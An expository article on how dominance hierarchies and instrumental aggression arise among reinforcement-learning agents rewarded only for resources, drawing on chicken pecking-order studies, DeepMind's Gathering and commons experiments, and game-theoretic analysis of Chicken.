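# Dominance Hierarchies among Reinforcement-Learning Agents Rewarded Only for Resources

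## Dominance in animals and reward in learning agents

A dominance hierarchy, or pecking order, is a ranking within a social group in which higher members attack or threaten lower ones, and lower ones give way. Biologists have described such rankings in hens, fish, paper wasps, hyenas, chimpanzees and people. An obvious explanation is that the animals want rank because natural selection favoured individuals that found winning rewarding, and that the ranking results from this desire. Researchers can test whether the desire is necessary by building agents (programs that observe a simulated world and act in it) with no built-in liking for fights or status. They reward the agents only for obtaining food or some other resource, and see whether a ranking based on aggression still arises.

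The answer depends on what counts as dominance and what counts as a drive. Biologists worked out most of the first by watching poultry.

### The hens

Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe (1894–1976), a Norwegian zoologist, began keeping records on his family's chickens when he was ten. He learned to tell the hens apart and noted who pecked whom. According to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022), he found that the hens often pecked each other when they competed for food. Some hens, which he named despots, could peck all the others, and some were pecked by everyone. He published the observations in German in 1922. Word Histories' *‘pecking order’* (2025) traces the English phrase to a 1927 translation of a book by the German zoologist Friedrich Alverdes.

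According to the journalist El-Hai (2016), in *The Chicken-hearted Origins of the 'Pecking Order'*, Schjelderup-Ebbe saw that rankings emerged from squabbles over food and that a defeated hen submitted to the winner from then on, but he believed that chickens inherit this acceptance of rank rather than learn it.

Others repeated the observations and confirmed them. Masure and Allee (1934), in *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon*, watched penned Brown Leghorns through the winter of 1932. When one bird pecked another, they counted the bird that retreated as subordinate. If both pecked, the one that eventually gave in was subordinate. They ignored meetings in which nothing happened. After 60 days with a flock of 13 pullets (young hens), they had the complete order. The top bird, RW, pecked all twelve others, the bottom bird, A, pecked none, and no pair ever reversed.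 The order was linear except for a loop near the bottom, where YY pecked M, M pecked Y, and Y pecked YY.

The hierarchy among eleven cockerels was less orderly. They fought more, a few pairs were still unsettled after 70 days, and the order contained six such triangles. One cockerel, BR, ranked just below the top bird but pecked him. BR then lost a fight to a cockerel he had often fought before, and a hard peck closed his eye. Masure and Allee took him out for two weeks. When they put him back, he had healed and apparently saw normally, but every bird outranked him, including one that nobody had previously seen peck another cockerel. They listed the defeat, the injury and the absence as possible causes but could not separate their effects.

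Masure and Allee gave the cockerels a little grain during the observations because the birds pecked relatively little without it. They did not keep mash constantly available, because doing so prevented most of the fighting. This is roughly what one would expect if pecking serves to get food. But it is weak evidence against a separate drive to dominate, because food also brings the birds close together, and an animal that enjoyed dominating others might do most of it near food.

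### A pattern between two individuals

In the second half of the twentieth century, biologists mostly stopped treating dominance as a trait of individual animals, such as bossy or meek hens. Strauss and colleagues describe how researchers who extended the idea from chickens to monkeys and apes often inferred dominance from how much an individual ate or mated, then found that food, mating and aggression were often only loosely correlated. The biologist Drews put together the definition that emerged from this debate by drawing on the competing versions. He defines dominance as a pattern in repeated hostile encounters between two individuals, in which the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating.

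Under this definition, a single victory does not establish dominance, because there is no pattern yet. A long run of fights that one side always wins after a struggle does not establish it either, because the loser has not started to give way. Dominance is a relationship between two animals, so the same hen can be dominant towards one neighbour and subordinate to another. In a simulation, an agent that ends up with most of the food may simply be the better forager, so an experimenter who wants to claim dominance has to look at who escalates and who yields.

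A flock of four hens can illustrate the remaining terms. If Ada and Bess meet at the feeder every day, and each time Ada steps up and Bess steps back, they have a dominance relationship in which Ada dominates Bess. With Cleo and Dot, the flock has six pairs of hens, and the six relationships together are its dominance hierarchy. If Ada dominates the other three, Bess dominates Cleo and Dot, and Cleo dominates Dot, the hierarchy is linear, meaning the hens can be ranked from top to bottom so that each dominates every hen below her. If Ada still dominates the other three, but Bess dominates Cleo, Cleo dominates Dot, and Dot dominates Bess, then Bess, Cleo and Dot form a cycle and cannot be ranked this way.

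A linear hierarchy is less likely to arise by chance in a larger group. If a coin toss settled each of the six pairs among four animals, 24 of the 64 equally likely outcomes would be linear. Thirteen hens form 78 pairs, and the chance that coin tosses would produce a linear hierarchy is about one in fifty trillion. The hierarchy among Masure and Allee's pullets was linear except for one relationship. Strauss and colleagues report that, across species, real hierarchies contain fewer cycles than chance would produce. Differences in size or strength account for some of this. Winner and loser effects, in which a past win or loss changes an animal's chances against its next, different opponent, may also contribute.

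Relationships also differ in how firm they are. A dominant animal may win every encounter or barely more than half. Masure and Allee's pigeons pecked back and forth, and a bird could chase another at the start of an hour and flee from it before the end. During the first 32 days, one female won about two-thirds as many encounters as she lost. After a month in which most of the flock paired off and she did not, she won more than five times as many as she lost against the same birds.

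Because of this variation, anyone who wants to measure dominance needs a cut-off. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, carry the biologists' definition over to software by counting how often each agent escalates. Write g(i) for the share of its meetings with agent j in which agent i escalates, and g(j) for j's share in the same meetings. Agent i dominates j when

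g(i) − g(j) > η,

where η is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the experimenter sets. With η at one half, Ada dominates Bess if Ada escalates in nine meetings out of ten and Bess in one. If each escalates half the time, they have no dominance relationship, however often they fight. The hierarchy is then a diagram with one arrow for every pair.

Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, distinguish two ways of gaining high standing, dominance and prestige. People yield to a dominant individual because they fear the harm that individual can do, but they defer freely to a prestigious one because they hope to learn from that individual's knowledge or skill. Everything that follows concerns dominance.

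### Learning by trial and error

The simulated agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions followed by higher reward become more frequent. At each step the agent observes something about its surroundings and takes an action, and the simulation returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. The policy starts close to random, and training gradually changes it towards whatever brings in more reward.

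The aim is more reward in total, over time, and that makes an agent's choices less short-sighted than the word "reward" suggests. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, use the standard formula for what an agent tries to maximise, the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Their default is 0.99, so an apple that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

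Their agents store an estimate, Q, of how much discounted reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step the agent corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q).

The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before, and the learning rate α sets how far that difference moves the estimate. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest Q. Otherwise it acts at random, because it needs random actions to learn what untested actions lead to. All its actions are random at the start of training, and one in ten are by the end.

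The term for the next situation lets an action that brings no reward itself become valuable. Suppose an agent finds a rival at the feeder and can either shove it or wait. Shoving earns zero, but the agent has already learned that a free feeder is worth 10 and a shared one 6. Each time the agent shoves and the rival leaves, the estimate for shoving moves closer to 0.99 × 10, or 9.9, while the estimate for waiting settles near 5.9. The agent ends up shoving. If the rival shoves back and both lose time, the situation after a shove is worth less, the estimate for shoving falls, and the agent may learn to wait or go elsewhere. This does not depend on whether the agent finds the shove itself pleasant. Aggression that an agent learns because it leads to something else that brings reward is called instrumental aggression.

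Learning is more complicated when the rival is also learning. In the simplest arrangement, which Leibo and colleagues use, each agent runs its own learning process and treats the other as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other is learning. But the rival's behaviour keeps changing, so an action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one, and each agent's adjustments change the conditions for the other. The agents' policies may keep changing for a long time, or each agent may settle into a policy adapted to the other's. A dominance relationship, if one forms, would be a pair of policies that had settled in this way.

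### Resource reward, intrinsic reward and evolved drive

An agent gets a resource reward only for obtaining a resource, such as an apple, and never for attacking, winning or ranking high in themselves. An intrinsic reward is one the designer gives the agent for an act or state itself, regardless of any resource it brings. For example, a programmer who gave an agent a point each time it hit another agent would be giving it an intrinsic reward for aggression.

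The counterpart in animals is an evolved drive, an inherited tendency to find something rewarding in itself. Schjelderup-Ebbe evidently thought that hens had such a drive for pecking, since he described the despot's face radiating joy at its "satisfied pecking-lust". The zoologist Noble (1939), in *The Rôle of Dominance in the Social Life of Birds*, treated the "dominance drive" as a motive separate from the sex drive and widespread among vertebrates. Part of his evidence came from swordtail fish, which form rankings as rigid as a hen flock's. When he cooled the water, their sexual behaviour disappeared before their dominance behaviour did. This suggests that their dominance behaviour was not sexually motivated. It does not show that they found rank rewarding, since fish that had merely learned whom to avoid might go on avoiding them in cold water.

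Modern biologists are more careful with the word but keep much of the idea. Zeng and colleagues argue from evolutionary models that, because top-ranking animals get more resources, selection should favour traits that help an animal compete for rank, and they expect a "dominance psychology" in humans and other species. They cite studies in which infants of six to ten months expect the larger or stronger party to get its way. These studies are good evidence that the ability to recognise dominance appears early, but they don't show whether anyone is born wanting dominance. An animal could inherit the ability to judge quickly who is stronger, and a good memory for who won last time, and still fight only for food.

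In a simulation the experimenter can separate these things by leaving one out. "Without evolved drives" means that nobody gave the agents a reward for attacking, winning or rank. In one of Leibo and colleagues' games, agents collect apples and can tag each other with a beam, which puts the tagged agent out of play for a while, but "No rewards are delivered to either player for tagging." Rachum and colleagues likewise report using a stock learning algorithm with no intrinsic rewards for Chicken Coop, their simulation of groups of agents that meet in pairs. Older models such as DomWorld, a simulation of primate groups by the biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk, work differently. DomWorld's agents also form rankings, but they have no reward to maximise and follow fixed rules about when to attack and when to flee, so the programmer determines their readiness to attack.

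Agents that learn from resource rewards have a built-in value for the resource, which stands in for hunger, but no built-in reward for dominance itself.

The designer also chooses the contest and its payoffs, including whether agents can attack, what an attacker gives up and how much the winner gains. Rachum and colleagues looked for the simplest contest that could produce dominance relationships and required it to have exactly two stable outcomes, one better for each player. Stable here means roughly that neither player gains by changing its own action alone. An unequal outcome was therefore available before any agent had learned anything. Their game also rewards players directly for their combination of choices, so winning the contest and getting the resource are the same event. In the apple game, an agent that has removed its rival must still pick up the apples. The designers of both games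 did not decide which agent would end up on top, or whether the agents would settle into a ranking at all.

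## Attacking rivals to collect more resources

In Gathering, a game designed by Leibo and colleagues, two agents move around a grid and get one point for each apple they collect. A collected apple disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. The first hit has no effect, but the second removes the rival from the game for a fixed time. Hitting a rival brings no reward, so an attacker can gain only time to collect apples without competition.

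An agent sees a window of the map that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. At every step it moves in one of four directions, turns left or right, fires the beam, or stands still. Each agent has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in this view and estimates Q for each action. The network is small, with two layers of 32 units.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of such agents for 40 million steps in different versions of the game. They varied how long apples took to grow back, which determined how scarce apples were, and how long a tagged agent stayed out of play. They measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the time both agents were in play, since a lone agent has nobody to shoot at.

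The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or when removed rivals stayed out of the game longer. This difference appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further learning, it almost always rose.

The agents learn that the beam is useful by firing it at random early in training. Some of these shots remove the rival, and the learning algorithm credits them with part of the value of the extra apples, just as it credited the shove at the feeder. This is instrumental aggression, though whether a trained habit is a means to an end in the full sense is a separate question.

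### When removing a rival pays

A simple calculation explains why both settings matter. Suppose the rival would have collected r apples per step and stays away for T steps. The attacker can pick up some share f of the apples that the rival leaves behind. Chasing and aiming take k steps, and in each of those steps the attacker gives up the c apples it would otherwise have collected. Removing the rival pays when

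f × r × T > c × k.

If the two agents forage equally well, r and c are equal and cancel, leaving f × T > k. The removal time, multiplied by the share of the rival's apples that the attacker can use, must be longer than the time the attack takes.

Scarcity matters mainly because it changes f. When apples are few, an agent spends most of its time waiting for one to appear, so it can easily collect the rival's share as well. When apples are plentiful, it already collects them about as fast as it can walk, so removing the rival hardly helps. The numbers below are illustrative, not experimental results. They assume that an attack takes ten steps and removes the rival for 25.

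| Illustrative case | Scarce map | Abundant map |
|---|---|---|
| Apples each agent collects per step while both are present | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Share of the rival's apples the attacker can pick up | all | one tenth |
| Extra apples during the rival's absence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Apples forgone while aiming | 0.5 | 5 |
| Net result | +0.75 | −3.75 |
| Removal time at which the attacker breaks even | 10 steps | 100 steps |

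The attacker gains the same number of extra apples on both maps, but on the abundant map it gives up ten times as many during the ten steps it spends aiming, so the attack isn't worthwhile there. On the scarce map, an attack would stop being worthwhile if the rival came back after fewer than ten steps, which is consistent with the finding that short removals produced less aggression. The table's figure for apples given up on the scarce map is probably too high, because an apple that nobody picks during the attack may still be there afterwards.

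In *Territory*, a pair of games in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), players claim resources that produce rewards over time. A player hit by the zapping beam is permanently removed, so T is the rest of the episode. Even a slow attack that gives up many resources may therefore bring a net gain if enough of the episode remains.

The calculation leaves out the rival's own beam. To include it, Leibo and colleagues treated a whole policy as a single choice. They took peaceful policies that had developed on rich maps with short removals and aggressive policies that had developed on poor maps with long removals. They matched peaceful against peaceful, peaceful against aggressive, and aggressive against aggressive, one episode at a time, and averaged the scores until the averages settled. They repeated this for each combination of apple regrowth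 and removal time.

Most of the combinations that posed a social dilemma were a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other player does, although both would earn more if neither attacked. In Leibo and colleagues' standard example, two peaceful players earn 3 each, two attackers earn 1 each, and a lone attacker earns 4 while its victim gets 0. Agents in Gathering therefore have two reasons to attack. An agent can gain by removing a peaceful rival, and it can protect itself from an aggressive one. Two attackers usually tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which an agent that never fires back doesn't get.

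In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the victim does better by fighting back than by giving way (1 instead of 0 in the example), so neither agent has a reason to learn to be subordinate. Two agents that take turns removing each other fight a lot, but neither is dominant. A stable dominance relationship requires payoffs that make yielding to an aggressive rival better than fighting back.

### Patience, memory and network size

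In their third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the game the same and changed the agents. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, attacked more. An attacker spends time aiming before it gets any extra apples, so an attack that benefits a patient agent may not benefit an impatient one. In the illustrative scarce map, where the attacker aims for ten steps and then has 25 steps alone, the attack is worth about +0.53 apples to an agent with γ = 0.99 and about −0.16 to an agent with γ = 0.9. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to attack, because they could not collect the apples as fast as they grew back.

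The second change was to the agents' memory. A deep Q-network learns from a store of its recent experience, which Leibo and colleagues set at either 100,000 steps or a million. Agents with the larger store attacked less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the rival makes its beam easier to avoid, and that the extra experience improves dodging more than aiming. A rival that is harder to hit raises k in the calculation above.

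Larger networks made the agents more aggressive. An agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track a moving target, which a very small network may not be able to learn. More capable agents are not more aggressive in every game, however. In Wolfpack, a hunting game from the same study, two wolves chase a prey and both are rewarded if both are close when one of them catches it. Agents with larger networks hunted together more often, because cooperation was the harder behavior to learn in that game.

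All three explanations fit the results, but a count of beam shots can't confirm them. An agent may fire more because its shots hit more often, or because they miss and it has to try again.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations that reached over 60,000 agents and evolved without any reward. Agents that gathered enough resources made slightly altered copies of themselves, and those that ran out died. An attack killed every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker, which could then eat the resources they dropped. Agents that could see their surroundings attacked less often than blind ones, even though about 75% of their attacks killed. Sight also made them better at finding free food, so they missed out on more food when they spent time attacking. Bejjani and colleagues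 add that blind agents sometimes reached high kill rates too, apparently when they crowded together, so the cause of the difference is hard to isolate.

Attacking a distant rival also takes more time. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulations with very large numbers of agents, includes a game about scarce food. After training, the agents rushed to the food first and tried to kill each other only when two of them came close, as one would expect if attacks are worthwhile only when the chase is short. The rewards in such games need checking, because attacks by agents rewarded for killing are no evidence that competition for food alone leads to aggression. For example, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, adapted MAgent for a survival game that rewarded agents for eating and, to a lesser extent, for killing,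 though their description also mentions a small penalty for killing.

### What later studies add

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a study in which language models write the agents' policies, still uses Gathering. In its version, two hits remove a rival for 25 steps, and apples grow back after 25 steps at about 120 places. That can supply nearly five apples per step, more than a few agents could collect even if each stepped onto an apple every time it moved. By the calculation above, a small group on this map would have little reason to attack. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes aggression in the game as a waste of time that lowers total welfare. On a scarce map, aggression can waste the group's time and lower its total welfare while each attacker still gains.

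Attacks mostly died out in a second study from 2026, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, which used a game called Harvest where apples grow back only near other apples. The number of times agents used their beam fell towards zero under almost every training method. The exceptions were HAPPO, a standard method for training groups of agents, and a variant of it that gives some weight to fairness.

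The decline has two possible causes, which the experiment does not separate. The beam in this version only moves the victim to a random starting place, so the attacker gets much less time alone than in Gathering. Several of the methods were also designed to spread rewards fairly over the group, which weakens an agent's incentive to take apples from the others. Telling which cause matters more would require testing agents that learn only from their own apples, under several removal times. Recent work with language-model agents in similar environments with scarce resources, such as *OpenSocialJax* (2026) and *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), does not settle this because those agents were already trained on human writing.

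### The commons: attack after depletion

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduces an earlier form of Harvest. In this game the agents create scarcity by harvesting, whereas in Gathering the designers set it. The chance that an apple grows back at an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares. It is 0.1 per step with more than four apples, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.01 with one or two. An empty spot with five apples nearby therefore refills after about ten steps on average, and one with a single apple nearby after about a hundred. With no apples nearby the chance is zero, so a patch that has been stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends.

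One hit with the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, the attacker gets no reward for a hit and the victim gets no penalty, but the attacker loses some time chasing and aiming. Each agent learns separately with a deep Q-network.

Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of learning. During about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents wandered at random at first, then learned to head for places with many apples and to stop using the beam, which brought them nothing. From about episode 900, they harvested so well that they stripped the map of apples. At the worst point, the apples were gone about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected fewer than half as many as when they moved at random.

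The agents began attacking each other around episode 1,500. They first did so when apples were very scarce, because tagging a rival could then keep it from an apple the attacker wanted, and then at higher and higher levels of abundance. Meanwhile the total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level. Tagged agents couldn't eat while they were out of the game, so fewer agents harvested at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents often stripped the map before the end of the episode, which is good evidence that removing rivals produced the recovery. *Gossip Agents* (2026) still attributes the result to the exclusion of competitors, not to voluntary restraint.

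Fighting can spread to richer conditions in the commons because the supply of apples depends on how many are left to regrow. A rival that takes an apple slows the growth of others nearby, and one that takes the last apple stops it. By keeping a rival off a patch, an attacker saves both the apples the rival would have eaten and those that would have grown from them, so an attack can be worthwhile even while plenty of apples remain. The earlier calculation, in which attacks were less worthwhile when food was abundant, assumed a fixed supply.

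Perolat and colleagues also calculated what an agent would earn by tagging or not tagging, depending on how many others tagged. After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers however many others tagged, so the only stable outcome was for everyone to tag. The group would have earned the most in total if seven agents had not tagged. Some tagging could therefore help the group, but individual incentives led to more tagging than was best for it.

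### Territory and inequality

To test whether an agent would learn to guard a territory, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map and to harvest there without using up the apples. It moved less than the others and collected more. The other eleven used up most of the apples elsewhere. Because the experimenters gave one agent the advantage, the result shows that an armed agent can learn to hold territory, but not how one agent becomes stronger than the rest.

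They therefore ran a second set of experiments in which all twelve agents had the beam, on four maps. The first had walls enclosing four regions with one entrance each. The second had the same kind of walls, but the apples in one corner lay closer together and so grew back faster. The third had extra entrances, and the fourth had no inner walls.

Equality here is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 when all agents collect the same amount. If one agent out of twelve collected everything, it would be 1/12, or about 0.08. Equality was lower on the maps where a single entrance made it easy to keep others out.

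Whether the same agent stayed ahead is better evidence of rank. Perolat and colleagues identified the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. On the maps with several entrances or no inner walls, it had no lasting advantage. Where the regions were equal and each had one entrance, it took most of the rewards for a long time, but the others eventually caught up. They never caught up on the map with the rich corner.

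An agent that learned early by luck could thus end up far ahead of others that had started with the same abilities. A lasting lead, however, required both a region that was easy to defend and one that was better than the others, and the experimenters had provided both.

Walls can also protect weaker agents. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test games for learning agents, compares an open Harvest map with one that divides the apples between two rooms. On the open map, a single agent trained for its own reward severely reduced what the others collected, typically by taking the last apple of a patch. With two rooms, it took more than one such agent to do the same damage. The harm came from overharvesting, so the comparison is about protecting a resource and not about winning fights. It still makes it less likely that walls simply favour the strongest agent, because a wall makes a region easier to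 defend for whichever agent holds it.

None of these measurements establishes a dominance hierarchy. The beam-use rate measures how often agents fire, but not which agent yields afterwards. Equality measures how the harvest is divided, and an agent can collect the most apples even if no other agent yields to it. Applying Rachum and colleagues' definition would require a separate count for each pair of agents, showing who attacks whom and who retreats.

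The agents can't tell their rivals apart, which is a further obstacle to a hierarchy. In the commons game, each agent appears blue to itself and all the others appear red. An agent can learn to avoid red agents near a certain entrance, but it can't learn to avoid one particular agent and challenge another. Even if one agent held the best region and the other eleven stayed away, the eleven would have no order among them.

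### When agents cannot attack

Scarcity doesn't have to lead to aggression, and the behaviour agents learn depends partly on what the designers let them do. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), AI agents repeatedly decide whether to try for a shared resource of limited capacity, without knowing that limit or how many other agents there are. They have no weapon, and the harm comes from crowding. When the resource was scarce, individual reinforcement learning and a mix of different models made it more likely that too many agents would try at once.

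Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a very different outcome. In their Trading Game, four agents look for fruit and greens, which grow on opposite sides of the map. An agent gets a reward of 0.1 per step for eating one kind of food and 1 per step for eating both at once, plus a reward for gathering fresh food. At night an agent in the dark loses up to 10 points per step, so the agents have to spend the night at a small campfire in the middle of the map. They have time to reach only one patch of food during the day, so an agent that gathers both kinds itself has to stay out in the dark.

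The agents can pick up food and put it down, half a unit at a time, but they cannot attack or trade directly. For about 55,000 rounds of training, they sat by the fire at night and ate what they had gathered. Then they began to swap food. In four of five runs, the agents formed two pairs, and each partner put down half a unit, moved to the other's square and picked up the food there. When Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent and tried to take food without giving any, its partner always took back the food it had offered.

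In the fifth run, the agents divided up the food patches differently. The purple agent gathered both kinds of food by itself, which meant spending some time in the dark. Blue and orange shared a single patch of fruit, and pink had a patch of greens to itself. Purple had little need to trade, so blue and orange both depended on pink for greens. Before trading with blue, pink put some greens down a little way off. Orange went to fetch them, and pink and blue traded undisturbed. This happened every time Garbus and Pollack tested the trained agents.

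To find out why, Garbus and Pollack took control of pink and kept it from leaving the greens. Orange then stood on the square that pink and blue needed and tried to get at the food they put down, so the greens had been keeping orange out of the way. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, the hypothesis in biology that animals with plenty of food let others take some because it isn't worth defending. Something similar appeared in three of ten further runs, in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

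The reasoning resembles the break-even calculation for an attack, but from the side of the agent that has the food. Garbus and Pollack estimate that losing half a unit of food lowers an agent's score by about 0.5 points, while a completed exchange raises it by about 4.5. If half a unit is enough to keep orange away, pink gains by giving it up. The result depended on the campfire, which brought the same agents together for long periods. When there was little or no penalty for staying out at night, the agents exchanged less and rarely gave anything in return.

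These agents had no means of violence, so we cannot say they preferred exchange to it. With a beam, pink might have lost less reward by removing orange for 25 steps than by feeding it, and orange might have been able to take all the greens. Adding a beam to the game would test this, particularly if the experimenters varied the removal time.

The fifth run does show one agent regularly giving way to another, and, unusually, the experimenters checked what happened when that agent didn't give way. The agents can also tell each other apart, because each appears in its own part of the picture. But this is not dominance in Drews's sense, because there had been no fights for either agent to win, and the game gave pink no way to escalate.

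## How identical learners split into dominant and subordinate

Chicken is the simplest game in which an agent does better by giving way to an aggressive rival than by fighting back. It is named after a dare in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves looks like a coward, but if neither swerves, they crash. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed a form of the game in 1973 as a model of animal fights. Biologists call the game hawk-dove. Two animals want the same item, and each can escalate (play hawk) or yield (play dove).

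Suppose two evenly matched animals compete for an item worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. If both escalate, each wins half the time and gets (V − C)/2 on average, while an animal that yields to an escalating rival gets 0. Fighting back is therefore worse than yielding when C is larger than V, which makes the game Chicken. If C is smaller than V, fighting back is better and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like most of the social dilemmas in Gathering.

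### The payoffs and the even mixture

Rachum and colleagues built Chicken Coop on these payoffs, which show what an agent earns in one round:

| | Opponent yields | Opponent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0 | −2 |
| Agent escalates | 5 | −10 |

Let q be the probability that the opponent escalates. An agent that yields earns −2q on average, and one that escalates earns 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q. Escalating is therefore better than yielding by

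5 − 13q.

Escalating is better by 5 against an opponent that never escalates and worse by 8 against one that always does. The two actions are equally good when the opponent escalates with probability q = 5/13, or about 0.38.

If both agents escalate with probability 5/13, neither can earn more by changing only its own behaviour. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it is called mixed because both agents randomise. Each agent earns an average of −10/13, or about −0.77, per round. Both escalate in about 15% of rounds, which lowers each agent's average by 1.48, while the rounds in which only one escalates raise it by just 0.71. Both would do better if they always yielded and earned 0, but then either could get 5 by escalating.

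The game has two other equilibria. In each, one agent always escalates and earns 5, while the other always yields and earns −2. Identical agents that learn separately almost never stay at the mixed equilibrium, where both behave the same way.

### Why a small difference grows

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed a very simple kind of learning. Two players repeatedly play a game with two actions each, and after every step each player shifts its probabilities slightly in the direction that would raise its expected payoff. In Chicken, that direction depends on the advantage of escalating. If the first agent escalates with probability p and the second with probability q, then at each step

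p changes by η(5 − 13q), and q changes by η(5 − 13p),

where η is a small step size. Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the agents start out almost the same, escalating 50% and 49% of the time. The formulas then give:

| Step | First agent escalates | Second agent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 43% | 40% |
| 20 | 45% | 33% |
| 30 | 58% | 19% |
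| 36 | 79% | 0% |
| 41 | 100% | 0% |

At first both agents escalate so often that escalating yields less reward than not escalating, so both cut back. The second agent faces a slightly more aggressive opponent, so it cuts back slightly more. This gives the first agent less reason to cut back. At about step 12 the second agent's escalation rate falls below 5/13. Escalating then yields more reward for the first agent than not escalating, so it escalates more often, which drives the second agent's rate down further.

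At each step, the average of the two rates moves 13% of the way to 5/13, while the gap between them grows by 13%. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, which attracts the agents in one direction and repels them in another. A smaller initial gap only delays the split. If the agents started a tenth as far apart, the split would take about 19 more steps.

Once one agent's rate is above 5/13 and the other's is below it, learning pushes each agent further towards its own role, and in this simple model the roles can no longer change. Agents that start exactly equal stay equal and end up at the mixed equilibrium, but real learners see different random samples of play, so they do not stay equal.

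The agent that becomes dominant need not be the better learner. If both agents start at 50% and one adjusts faster, the faster one becomes subordinate under the same equations, because it is the first to learn that escalating loses it points.

The two agents must also learn separately. If a single policy plays both sides and cannot tell which side it is on, p and q are always equal. The policy then settles at 5/13, and no dominance relationship can form.

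Identical agents can split even when splitting lowers their combined earnings. Suppose two yielding agents earned 6 each, a lone escalator earned 7 and its opponent 2, and two escalating agents earned nothing. The advantage of escalating would be 1 − 3q, where q is the probability that the opponent escalates. This advantage falls as q rises, so the agents would still split. They would then earn 9 between them instead of the 12 they would earn if both yielded.

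### How general the split is

Researchers have proved similar results for more realistic learning rules. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studied a large family of rules that favour the actions with the highest payoffs so far, without letting the learner commit too abruptly. It showed that an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby learners only if it is strict, meaning that each player has a single best reply. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) showed that strict equilibria do attract nearby learners with high probability, even when each learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. In Chicken, the two unequal equilibria are strict and the mixed one is not.

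Learners can stay near some mixed equilibria without converging to them. So and Ma (2025) identify which ones in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*. They take an agent's payoff and subtract what it would have earned by playing its equilibrium mixture against the same opponent, which leaves the part that the agent's own choice controls. If the players could all raise this part of their payoffs by changing their behaviour together, the mixed equilibrium lacks the stability that So and Ma require.

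In Chicken this part of the payoff is the same for both agents:

−13 × (p − 5/13) × (q − 5/13).

Whenever one agent escalates more than 5/13 of the time and the other less, each earns more than the mixture would against the same opponent, so the mixed equilibrium fails the test. When one always escalates and the other always yields, this advantage is about 3.08 for each. The dominant agent earns 5, whereas the mixture would earn 1.92 against an opponent that always yields. The subordinate earns −2, whereas the mixture would earn −5.08 against an opponent that always escalates. The subordinate is worse off than at the mixed equilibrium, where it earned −0.77, but it would do even worse if it alone went back to the mixture.

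None of these proofs deals directly with neural networks that learn from images. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two deep Q-networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent started at one edge and got a reward for reaching the opposite one, a large penalty for hitting the other agent, and a small penalty for every frame it spent on the way. In one layout the agents faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles.

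Both layouts were symmetrical, but the agents learned different roles. One went straight across, while the other stepped aside or waited. The agent that happened to reach its target first during training learned to go straight. It could then refine that strategy, while the other agent had to learn its own with the first one repeatedly coming straight at it.

Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many training runs they made, so their result shows that the split can happen but not how often. The agents had no weapons, and the "aggressive" one just didn't move out of the way, risking a crash that would harm both.

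### What each rank earns

In a group, every pair can split in this way. Suppose six agents form a linear hierarchy and meet in random pairs, so each meets the other five equally often. An agent earns 5 against every opponent it dominates and −2 against every opponent that dominates it. The top agent earns 5 per round. The second earns 5 against four opponents and −2 against one, an average of 3.6. Each further step down lowers the average by 1.4.

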